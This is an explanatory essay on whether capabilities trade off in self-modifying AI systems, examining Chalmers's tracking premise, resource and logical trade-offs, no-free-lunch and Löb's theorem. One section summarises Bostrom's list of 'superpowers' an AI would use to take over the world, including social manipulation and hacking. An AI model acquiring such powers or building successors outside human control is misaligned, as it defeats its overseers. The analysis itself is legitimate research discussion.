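# Capability profiles and whether capabilities trade off in self-modifying AI systems

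## What is a capability profile, and when do two capabilities trade off?

A self-improving AI system changes its own instructions, tools, code or design, or builds its successor, and then works with the result. Such a system might redesign itself superbly through many rounds and still be poor at chemistry or at negotiating a contract. That would contradict an expectation that I. J. Good in 1965 and David Chalmers in 2010 both argued from, that a machine which gets better at designing machines will get better at much else too. The system may simply have had no chemistry to learn from. Or being good at redesign may use up something that being good at chemistry needs, in which case the two capabilities trade off. Some trade-offs would last however much the system grew and others would ease, so it matters which kind a system has.

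### Profiles and frontiers

A capability profile is a list of scores, one for each of many kinds of task, instead of a single overall score. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a system on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and giving the same tests to a sample of adults. The score for each faculty would be the percentage of people the system beats, so all the scores would be in the same unit. They would test the whole system, including its tools, and they acknowledge that this oddly makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it. This is surely the right choice for systems that rewrite their own tools, since testing only the bare model would miss much of the improvement.

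The entries in a capability profile can be faculties, like memory, or tasks, like chemistry, and the same system can look strong on one kind of list and weak on the other. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which also uses ten domains, describes "capability contortions", where a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness, for instance by looking things up because its memory is bad. Such a system may do well on a chemistry task despite a weak underlying faculty. The profiles that matter here are lists of tasks.

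Researchers call an uneven profile "jagged". Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the word to a study that Ethan Mollick co-authored. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that match experts on hard problems but fail at things most people find simple. Jaggedness describes the shape of a profile, which is separate from its level. For example, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports AI systems whose profiles have much the same shape at different levels.

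Self-improvement ability, meaning how well a system produces better versions of itself, can be one entry in the list. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) already has a category for it, alongside one for cybersecurity and one for biology and chemistry. In the card's ratings, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the release's two models fall in the same band as each other in both of the other categories, but only Astra reaches the "High" band for self-improvement. The bands are wide, so models in the same band can still differ considerably. The self-improvement entry also summarizes many narrower abilities. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), coding agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

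A fixed budget of memory, data, computing and time limits which capability profiles any design can achieve. The frontier is the set of achievable profiles in which no score can rise unless another falls. Two capabilities trade off when moving along the frontier means giving up some of one for more of the other.

A system inside the frontier can improve on one task without getting worse at another. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was a "Pareto improvement" over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the economists' term for a change that makes something better and nothing worse. Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and also refused fewer harmless ones. Those two aims conflict in any given model, because a more cautious model tends to refuse more of everything. The result alone doesn't show whether the older model was inside the frontier or the frontier moved outward between the two models.

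### Logic, budgets and accidents

Some trade-offs, called logical trade-offs, hold for every possible system, whatever its resources. For example, someone who has to call a coin before it lands can call heads with any probability p. Their success rate is then p on coins that land heads and 1 − p on coins that land tails, so the two rates always add up to one, however much they think about the call. A language model faces the same trade-off if it has to write out the date "03/04/2026" in words and nothing in the text shows whether the writer is British or American. Increasing its accuracy on dates from British writers lowers its accuracy on dates from American writers by the same amount, and a larger model does no better. Another line of context would help, but it would change the task.

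A resource trade-off holds when the resource is fixed and can ease when there is more of it. A student with ten hours to study for two exams can raise one mark only by lowering the other, but with twenty hours could raise both. In AI, the limited resource may be training data or network size, so more practice on code leaves less room for chemistry. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, state this as a theorem. They treat training as a fixed amount of updating divided among the capabilities. If one capability gets a larger share, the gain their model guarantees for the others falls on average. The theorem has an exception, which may be its more important part. When two capabilities rely on shared structure, an update that helps one also helps the other.

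Other losses are side effects of training that a different method at the same budget would have avoided. For example, a developer who trains a model further on nothing but code may find that it has become worse at chemistry, when mixing in some chemistry data would have preserved that ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 release may be another example. The company found that both models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries afterwards. Zvi thinks this repaired part of the damage. It is hard to tell from outside whether the rest was avoidable.

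In general, a falling score looks the same on a chart whether a limited budget forced the fall or a careless method caused it. The only way to find out is to look for a method that keeps both capabilities. A score that was always low is even weaker evidence of a trade-off. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the uneven capabilities of current systems to a missing training signal, because some mental functions leave few traces in the human behavior that models learn from. If so, the low scores reflect missing data, and raising them need not lower any others.

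### What a system changes when it changes itself

A current AI agent consists of a language model and a harness. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the tools, the stored memory, the reusable skills, the code that runs the whole system, and the context, which is the text the model receives at each call. In each round of self-improvement, as the paper describes it, the system drafts a changed version of itself, gets feedback on the draft, and keeps or drops the change. Changes it keeps carry over to the next round.

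The harness is the easiest part to change. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, edits its own program and stores the versions it has evaluated, any of which can become the parent of a new one. In Hyperagents, a related system, even the part that proposes edits can be edited. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. But harness changes don't alter the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and this probably limits what they can achieve. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that a new harness can widen the range of code changes a frozen model can reach, but only up to a best quality that depends on the weights.

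A system can also change its weights. SEAL, which Zhou and colleagues also describe, writes its own training material and trains on it. It then uses the updated model's task performance as a reward for learning to write better material. Ren and colleagues describe this route as slower, with gains that are more stable and spread over varied tasks. *SIA* (2026) combines the two approaches, revising the harness until that stops producing gains and then training the weights.

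A further step is to design a successor, a new model with its own size, architecture and training data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that could do this with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". Anthropic sees the gap as mostly one of judgement, because its models carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as skilled people but are much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

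The level at which a system changes itself determines which resource limits stay fixed. If it edits only its harness, its weights still lack whatever they had no room for, though the harness can retrieve outside information, such as a chemistry textbook. Retraining can shift capacity between code and chemistry within a network of the same size. A successor can have a larger network, which moves the frontier of achievable capability profiles.

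People use "recursive self-improvement" for all of these. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that in work on software agents the term now covers loops that improve something outside the model while the model stays frozen. OpenAI applies it to any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure can run the loop together. A narrower sense, in which self-improvement is recursive when each improved version is better at making the next improvement, is more useful for thinking about trade-offs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with distinguishing this greater capacity to improve from success at tasks. An agent that writes itself a better debugger may fix more bugs without getting better at deciding what to change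 next.

### The confinement claim

The confinement claim is that trade-offs keep a self-improving system good at little besides improving itself. The idea has no settled name in the literature, and people who find it plausible may understand it quite differently.

They may mean that the system cannot do other tasks well, which is a claim about the frontier. For example, it would give a bad answer about how to make some compound, even with plenty of time and every incentive to try, because no design within its budget is good at both redesign and chemistry.

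They may mean only that the system happens not to do other tasks well. Perhaps its makers selected it on coding tests and never looked at anything else. It would get the same low marks in chemistry, but some ordinary training would raise them, so "confinement" seems too strong a word.

Or they may mean that the system never turns to other tasks. It could learn chemistry, and would be good at it, but it spends all its time redesigning itself. A tight budget gives it some reason to do this, but the rest of the reason must come from its goals or instructions.

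*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents an economic model that comes fairly close to the claim. It assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals. Research at the fastest rate then requires a specialist that cannot accumulate power itself and would have to build and switch on another AI to do so. But a system that is hopeless at chemistry is not meaningfully confined if it can build another system that excels at it, so a claim about what a system cannot do must also cover what it can build. Anthropic expects instead that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science, though it offers no measurement to support this.

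### A budget of ten units

On the "cannot" reading, two capabilities can trade off and still both improve. Suppose that self-improvement and chemistry share a budget of 10 units, with 8 going to self-improvement and 2 to chemistry, and that ability at each is proportional to the units it gets. The trade-off is strict, since every unit for one comes out of the other. If the work on self-improvement then doubles the budget to 20 and the split stays the same, self-improvement gets 16 units and chemistry gets 4, so ability at both doubles. The trade-off is still there, because a fifth unit for chemistry would have to come from self-improvement.

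If the budget doubles, chemistry's share must halve for the amount allocated to chemistry to stay the same. That amount is c × B, where B is the budget and c is chemistry's share of it, so when B rises, the amount grows unless c falls by at least the same factor.

| Doublings so far | Budget | Chemistry's units at a constant 20% share | Share that would hold chemistry at 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
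| 0 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 10% |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 5% |
| 3 | 80 | 16 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 10,240 | 2,048 | 0.02% |

A shrinking share of the budget is not enough to establish a trade-off, because a capability can still improve if the total budget grows fast enough. Suppose chemistry's share falls by a quarter in every round. After ten rounds it has dropped from 20% of the budget to about 1%, but chemistry now gets 115 units, up from 2. The profile has become far more lopsided, even though chemistry's level has risen more than fiftyfold. Someone who wants to know whether the system can design a new catalyst needs to look at chemistry's level rather than its share.

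Real abilities seldom grow in proportion to resources. If each doubling of chemistry's units adds only a fixed number of points to its score, the score rises more slowly but keeps rising unless it hits a ceiling. Shared structure of the kind Shu and Wei allow for would speed up the rise, because some of the resources the system uses for self-improvement would also count towards chemistry. Interference between the two would slow it.

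The example also assumes that chemistry can use the gains. It can use extra computing, but it may not be able to use a trick that speeds up only the rewriting of harness code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability. If the gains help only self-improvement, its 8 units do the work of 16, while chemistry's 2 units still do the work of 2. The effective total rises from 10 to 18, and chemistry's share falls by the same factor, from 20% to 11%.

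## Why does an intelligence explosion depend on capabilities rising together?

In an intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. The statistician I. J. Good made the case for it in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people. It could design a machine better at designing than itself, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind.

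Good's definition requires the first ultraintelligent machine to beat people across a broad range of abilities, including chemistry and negotiation as well as machine design. But its successors only have to be better at design for the explosion to continue. Good wrote of "even better machines" without specifying what they would be better at. He knew that being better at one thing doesn't mean being better at another. In a line that appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he said that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people in imagination.

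The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing step explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts with a version of the argument that has the same gap as Good's, because it puts every system on a single scale of intelligence. This version rests on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. With only one scale, it can't represent a system whose ability in chemistry lags behind its other abilities. But some researchers doubt that there is any single thing called intelligence, and even if there is one in humans, the abilities that go together in people might not go together in machines. So Chalmers rebuilt the argument without assuming a single general intelligence.

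### The argument with two capacities

The new version uses a self-amplifying capacity G and a capacity H that people care about for its own sake. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some specific reasoning ability for H. Here, G can be self-improvement ability and H can be chemistry ability. Every system has a positive value for each, so G(a) measures system a's ability to improve itself and H(a) measures its ability in chemistry.

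G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b),

H(a) / H(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

A system with twice the self-improvement ability of another must then be at least twice as good at chemistry.

G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level y, there is a level x such that every system with G(a) > x has H(a) > y. For example, if self-improvement ability loosely tracks chemistry ability, then every system with enough self-improvement ability exceeds any given level of chemistry ability, though the amount needed for that level can be enormous.

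Chalmers also defines G′(a) as the highest G among all the systems that a could create, and H′(a) as the highest H among them. For example, if H is swimming speed, a coach who was never fast could have a low H but a high H′ by training fast swimmers.

He calls G self-amplifying, relative to us, on two conditions. We can create a system with more G than we have, and G strictly tracks G′ in every system downstream from us. "Downstream" means that a chain of creation leads from us to the system, with G rising at every link. The argument then has two premises:

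- **Growth premise:** G is self-amplifying relative to us.
- **Tracking premise:** G loosely tracks H in systems downstream from us.

The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be systems with G and H far beyond human levels. A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their capacity to create other systems, such as a war or a lack of interest.

The proof is by induction. Call humanity AI₀, and let AI₁ be the best system at self-improvement that humanity can create, so that G(AI₁) = G′(AI₀). Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁) / G(AI₀), which is more than 1. Because G strictly tracks G′, the step from AI₀ to AI₁ multiplies G′ by at least δ as well:

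G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀) = δ × G(AI₁).

So AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, with at least δ times AI₁'s G. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and every later system, so G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀). Since δ is more than 1, G eventually passes any level. Loose tracking means that for any standard of ability in chemistry, some level of G guarantees that a system meets it, and the chain will pass that level.

The growth premise supports only the increase in G, and H enters the argument only at the last step. Someone can therefore accept that machines will keep getting better at improving themselves, without limit, and still deny that they will get good at chemistry, for example.

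Chalmers shows that weaker assumptions would also be enough. For example, G and H could amplify each other, with high levels of both leading to higher levels of each. This version might be more realistic if AI research turned out to need broad ability, because a system that was very bad at everything else would then stall at self-improvement too.

### 12 generations or 245

The conclusion doesn't specify how long H takes to rise. Suppose that G starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation, so that it passes 100 in the twelfth generation. Suppose also that chemistry ability is H = 1 + ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each generation then adds about 0.41 to H. This is still loose tracking, because H eventually passes every level, but H takes 245 generations to reach 100. If a generation took a month, self-improvement ability would rise a hundredfold within a year, while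 chemistry ability would take more than twenty years to make the same increase.

A capability can also have a ceiling. If H = 10 − 9/G, chemistry improves in every generation but never reaches 10.

| Generation | G | H = 1 + ln G | H = 10 − 9/G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 130 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| 23 | 11,223 | 10.3 | just under 10 |
| 245 | about 10⁴³ | 100.3 | just under 10 |

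When H has a ceiling, only G explodes. Chalmers informally describes loose tracking as meaning that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. A capability that always rises a little but never passes its ceiling seems to fit that description. It doesn't meet his formal definition, which requires H to pass every level, and the proof depends on the formal definition.

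The early rows of the table are also misleading. For more than twenty generations, the capability with a ceiling is ahead of the one that grows forever. Someone who saw only the first dozen generations would probably conclude that the capability with a ceiling was the one keeping up with self-improvement. Short experiments on self-improving systems may mislead in the same way.

All these numbers depend on the scale. Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Rescaling can also turn linear growth into exponential growth. If we replaced the score H = 1 + ln G with the exponential of H − 1, the chemistry score would equal G exactly and strict tracking would hold, even though the system would be no better at chemistry than before. Chalmers accepts that the scale matters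 and asks for a measure that fits our intuitive sense of how much better one system is than another. It seems safer to measure H by definite achievements, like designing a catalyst that no human team has been able to design, and to ask how much G each one requires.

### Where the argument can fail

Chalmers groups the ways the argument could fail by the part they undermine. *Structural obstacles* undermine the growth premise. People might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or might be unable to design anything more capable than themselves. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to about 21% in total, however many generations follow.

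*Correlation obstacles* make the tracking premise false because G explodes without anything else of interest rising with it. Chalmers's example is a machine that becomes much better at programming but no better at solving scientific or social problems, waging war or making peace. "Correlation obstacle" is his term for what the confinement claim describes.

*Manifestation obstacles* can occur even if both premises are true. The systems could create better successors but never do, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources or a lack of motive. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle to an explosion.

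Resource trade-offs are hard to classify under this scheme. Chalmers notes in passing that a shortage of resources can either stop a system from using a capacity or mean that it never had the capacity. A system without enough memory for both redesign and chemistry could be classified either way.

The confinement claim is also stronger than necessary to refute the tracking premise, at least when it is about what a system *cannot* do. Suppose that half of the possible designs with very high G are excellent at chemistry and the other half are hopeless at it. G then does not loosely track chemistry, because a system with very high G may still be hopeless at it. But a self-improver is not confined, because it can choose a successor from the good half. It would be confined only if all the designs were hopeless. Chalmers allows for the mixed case by requiring the correlation only within some type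 of system that can go on producing its own type. If the good half is such a type, his argument still works.

### Building a chemist instead of being one

Chalmers's main reply to the correlation obstacle is that G need not track H, as long as it tracks H′, the capacity to create systems with H. In his example, it isn't very plausible that better designers are happier, but it is somewhat more plausible that they are better at creating happy systems. Systems with H could then appear in the main line of descent or in offshoots, if the designers choose to build them.

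This reply works best against trade-offs. Suppose the earlier system, which split 10 units between self-improvement and chemistry, had a second machine of the same size. It could use that machine to build an offshoot that spends all 10 units on chemistry. The trade-off is just as strict for the offshoot, but the offshoot doesn't need to be capable of self-improvement. A trade-off limits what one system can have at once, and H′ doesn't require one system to have both capabilities.

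The reply doesn't help if H itself is limited. H′ is the highest H among the systems that can be built, so it can't exceed a ceiling that applies to every possible system. For example, no designer, however good, can build a machine that calls coin tosses before the coins land and whose success rates on heads and tails add up to more than one.

Most cases that people care about are in between. Excellent chemists are possible, but there is some reason to doubt that skill at building better self-improvers is also skill at building chemists. A system that rewrites its own code can quickly find out whether the new version is better by running it on coding tests. To build a chemist, it would need chemistry data and a way to mark the answers, which might require laboratory work. Neither necessarily becomes easier to get as the system's coding improves.

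A parody of Good's argument illustrates the doubt. A teacher in the audience at Berkeley put it to Chalmers, who retells it in his 2012 reply to commentators, also called *The Singularity*. In the parody, a "superteacher", better at teaching than any existing teacher, could teach even better teachers, so there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers responds that a teacher who is 10% better may not turn out pupils who are 10% better. H′ raises the further question of whether the children at the end of the chain would learn any more chemistry, even if each generation of teachers did get better at training teachers.

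In 2010 Chalmers called the extent of the correlation "a substantive open question", but he suspected that enough capacities would correlate to make an explosion interesting. Whether AI systems can build abilities they lack is partly an empirical question.

### Bostrom's superpowers and Yudkowsky's definition

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take over the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He argues that an AI with the first of these could use it to acquire the rest. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the example of an AI that uses its research skills to build social skills. An AI might start out good at programming and bad with people, but Bostrom sees no reason to expect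 it to stay that way.

This is close to Chalmers's reply about H′, except that the system adds the ability to itself instead of building an offshoot. The trade-off then returns, because new social skills take up memory that something else was using, unless the system has also grown. Bostrom leaves open whether a system could have some of the superpowers but lack others for a significant time.

A bigger problem is that the claim may be true only by definition. If "intelligence amplification" means skill at raising every kind of intelligence, then a system that has it can raise its own social intelligence. But an agent that is very good at rewriting its own code may lack that skill. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* identifies three notions of intelligence in Bostrom's book, one of which is a single scale of general effectiveness. It finds it more plausible that human abilities draw on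 many skills, which sometimes support each other, sometimes are largely unrelated and sometimes interfere with each other.

Even general intelligence might not bring the power that people worry about. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to mice, but Davis asks what follows if it compares to us more as an elephant does to a mouse.

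Eliezer Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, which means steering events toward a goal, in many kinds of situation, without using a lot of resources. Becoming more intelligent in this sense requires improving across many domains. The chess computer Deep Blue was a powerful optimizer, but only of chess positions. A machine that got better only at redesigning itself would hardly be getting more intelligent, so it would not be having an intelligence explosion. That seems a sensible use of the word, but it doesn't show that such a machine is impossible. Anyone who sees a machine improving itself and concludes that it is becoming more intelligent, in Yudkowsky's sense, has assumed the tracking premise.

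Some improvements, such as greater speed, spread to other capabilities by themselves. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence. A system that makes itself run a hundred times faster can do a hundred times as much of any work that consists only of thinking, including in chemistry. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. But speed doesn't supply abilities the system lacks. A self-improver that knew no chemistry would produce the same wrong answers faster. Walsh, adapting an idea of the writer Vernor Vinge, says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

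### The dispute over growth

Thorstad (2024) makes the best-developed criticism of the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He doubts that machine intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by as much as ours exceeds that of mice. He thinks the claim that it would is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

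An intelligence explosion could slow because good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps become instantaneous and the remaining tenth can't speed up, the process gets only ten times faster. Energy, money and the laws of physics also impose limits. For example, the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

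Thorstad also cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs. This relationship has the same form as H = 1 + ln G, with computing power in place of G, so such slow, loose tracking may be fairly common. But the pattern depends on the choice of scale here too. Strength in chess and Go is usually measured by Elo rating, where every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so linear gains in Elo are exponential gains in odds.

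Thorstad also questions Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had observed that a relatively small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person determined whether they designed a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that Chalmers has shifted from intelligence to design ability, and says that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing intelligent systems.

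Bostrom defines the rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort, divided by "recalcitrance", which is how much effort each further gain takes. If a system's effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and he cites the historical doubling of computer hardware as support. Thorstad replies that recalcitrance was rising while hardware was doubling. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep chips doubling on schedule grew eighteenfold.

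These are serious objections to the growth premise, but they give little support to confinement. Thorstad's remark about Turing comes closest because it separates two abilities, but Turing's cleverer contemporaries had high H and low G, and confinement needs the reverse. Walsh similarly argues that the case for an explosion confuses the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve that intelligence. He observed in 2016 that better speech recognition had not led to better deep learning, and that people had made all the improvements to the algorithms. Coding agents now do some of that work. In any case, the tracking premise is about what comes with a high G, so a speech recognizer that can't redesign itself is no counterexample, whereas a system that was superb at redesigning itself and bad at other things would be.

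The tracking premise has received much less attention. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers doesn't discuss the correlation obstacle. He says he is mildly disappointed that nobody focused on the proportionality thesis, since his argument may depend largely on it. He comes closest to discussing correlation in his remarks about what intelligence is. Daniel Dennett had complained that any measure people devise will be anthropocentric, and Chalmers answers that it will at least capture something people care about. Susan Greenfield had argued that AI might lack understanding, and Chalmers answers that his argument still works if we replace intelligence with understanding. That is true only if understanding amplifies itself or rises with something that does, which needs separate evidence.

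Thorstad's criticism makes the tracking premise harder to rely on. If G could grow forever, even very loose tracking would eventually produce a superb chemist. But if G levels off at 100 times its starting value, a capability that follows H = 1 + ln G stops at about 5.6.

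## Can logic alone make a self-improving system bad at other tasks?

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) points out that general-purpose software may get worse in one area as it improves in another, which makes it hard to call the new version an improvement. That possibility is easy to accept, but to show that logic alone forces this trade-off, we would need a proof that any system superb at redesigning itself must be bad at another task, such as chemistry, however much memory and time it has. Several well-known theorems limit every possible program, so they are the natural place to look for such a proof.

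### No free lunch

The most familiar candidate comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They treat a problem as a function f that gives each point in a finite set a value from another finite set. A search algorithm looks at one point at a time, never the same point twice, and uses the values it has seen to choose where to look next. Its performance after m looks depends only on the list d of values it has found. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any list d,

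Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over every possible function f. All algorithms therefore have the same average performance over all functions. An algorithm that beats random search on some functions must do worse than random search, on average, on the rest.

The smallest interesting case has two points, A and B, and two possible values, 0 and 1. This gives four functions, few enough to check by hand. The goal is to find a 1.

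| f(A) | f(B) | Looking at A first | Looking at B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never finds a 1 | never finds a 1 |
| 0 | 1 | second look | first look |
| 1 | 0 | first look | second look |
| 1 | 1 | first look | first look |

Each algorithm succeeds at the first look on two functions and at the second look on one, and it fails on the remaining one. Their averages are therefore equal, as the theorem requires.

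Suppose that self-redesign is the problem in the third row and chemistry is the problem in the fourth. An algorithm that starts with A finds a 1 immediately on both. It does worse in the second row, but that may not be a problem anybody has. Because the theorem treats all functions alike, it guarantees a loss somewhere but not on chemistry or any other particular task.

With more points, there are far more functions on which a system can do badly without it mattering. There are 2¹⁰⁰ functions from 100 points to {0,1}, but fewer than 2⁹¹ programs of 90 bits or less. So at least 511 out of every 512 functions have no description much shorter than the full list of their 100 values, which means they have almost no pattern. A system can do badly on these functions and still be excellent at both redesign and chemistry.

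*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses simple counting to prove a similar result for learning. If a learner has seen a function's values at m of n points, and each point has k possible values, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit what it has seen. At any unseen point, each of the k values is correct for the same number of those functions. For example, a learner that knows only that f(A) = 1 has two functions left in the table, one with f(B) = 0 and one with f(B) = 1, so neither guess about f(B) is better.

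If all functions were equally likely, this would hurt self-improvement at least as much as chemistry. A system might keep a new version of itself because that version did better on last week's tests, but those results would be no evidence that it would do better next week. So anyone who imagines a system that reliably improves itself is already assuming that its problems have some pattern.

The assumption that all cases count equally is also a main target of *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), a philosophical analysis of the claim that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Wolpert and Macready argue that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it actually meets, and they don't claim that real problems all count equally. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the corresponding formula for learning,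 an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. In the search example, one list holds the algorithm's score on each function and the other holds the probability of meeting that function. If the third and fourth rows each have probability one half, starting with A succeeds at the first look every time, and starting with B succeeds half the time.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from these theorems that "general learning" has no meaning until someone specifies a range of tasks. That seems right, but the range can include both redesigning AI systems and doing chemistry.

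### Sequences built to defeat a predictor

A diagonal argument does single out a particular task for each system. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) considers programs that read a string of bits and predict the next one. For any such program p, there is a sequence that p always gets wrong. Its first bit is the opposite of p's first guess, its second bit is the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the first, and so on:

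x₁ = 1 − p(nothing), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), …

For example, suppose p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. The sequence that defeats it is 10101010…, which simply alternates. A predictor that repeats the bit from two places back would soon get this sequence right. If it guesses 0 for the first two bits, the sequence that defeats it is 11001100…. A predictor that looks four places back can learn that one, but every such improvement creates a new failure on some other sequence.

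Guessing at random doesn't help a predictor much, because the sequence can always continue with the bit to which the predictor gives a lower probability. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

Legg uses this construction to show that powerful predictors must be complex. He measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. If a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then the sequence that contradicts each of its guesses must have complexity greater than n, because p can't learn it. But a program for that sequence needs only a copy of p and a few instructions for flipping its guesses, so p itself must be at least n minus a constant in length.

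A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must be about a million bits long, and about 1,000,041 bits plus a constant are enough. So a system can greatly extend the range of sequences it can predict by adding roughly one bit of program for each extra bit of complexity.

Even this limit applies only to rather strange sequences. Legg also describes a short, fixed predictor that can learn any sequence whose nth bit some program can produce within 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. That includes every sequence that anyone could compute in practice. The predictor runs all programs up to a certain length and uses one whose output matches the bits so far. It is too slow for anyone to use, since after 100 bits it would need around 10⁶⁰ steps for its next guess.

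These results don't imply that a self-improving system can only be good at improving itself. The sequence that defeats a system depends on that system, and a different system may predict the sequence easily. A catalyst's behavior, by contrast, doesn't depend on what a program predicts. A system that specializes in redesigning itself also has a sequence it can't predict, provided it makes predictions, so specializing doesn't avoid this limit.

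Legg's last theorem is more relevant to self-improvement. In any consistent formal system, beyond some level of complexity, no proof can establish a predictor's full power. He estimates this level at around 1,000 bits. Very general predictors would then have to come from experiment, and a self-improver that required proof could not adopt them.

### Löb's theorem and trusting a successor

A system that acts only on proofs also has trouble approving its own successors. Write □P for "P has a proof from the system's axioms". Löb's theorem, which applies to the usual formal systems that include arithmetic, is that

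if the axioms prove □P → P, then they prove P.

The formula □P → P means that if the system can prove P, then P is true. Suppose a system could prove this formula for every statement P. It could then prove it for the false statement 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

Suppose that an agent will switch on a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be harmless. The successor has the same axioms and acts only when it has proved an action harmless. The agent can't check every action in advance, because a better successor is meant to think of things the agent didn't. Instead, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves harmless is harmless. Because they share axioms, this amounts to proving that the agent's own proofs of harmlessness can be trusted. By Löb's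 theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions that it can already prove harmless.

The agent may be able to vouch for a successor with weaker axioms. But that successor would need a still weaker one, and the chain would lose some reasoning ability at every step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They want agents to "tile", meaning that each approves building a very similar agent with similar goals, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Some ways around the obstacle lead to the procrastination paradox, in which each version leaves the work to the next.

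Reasoning with probabilities may be a better solution. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, and they sketch some positive results. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it doesn't prefer to modify that version. Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its response to every possible observation in one calculation. They assume the payoff depends only on the agent's behavior. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behavior, and so the same payoff, without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

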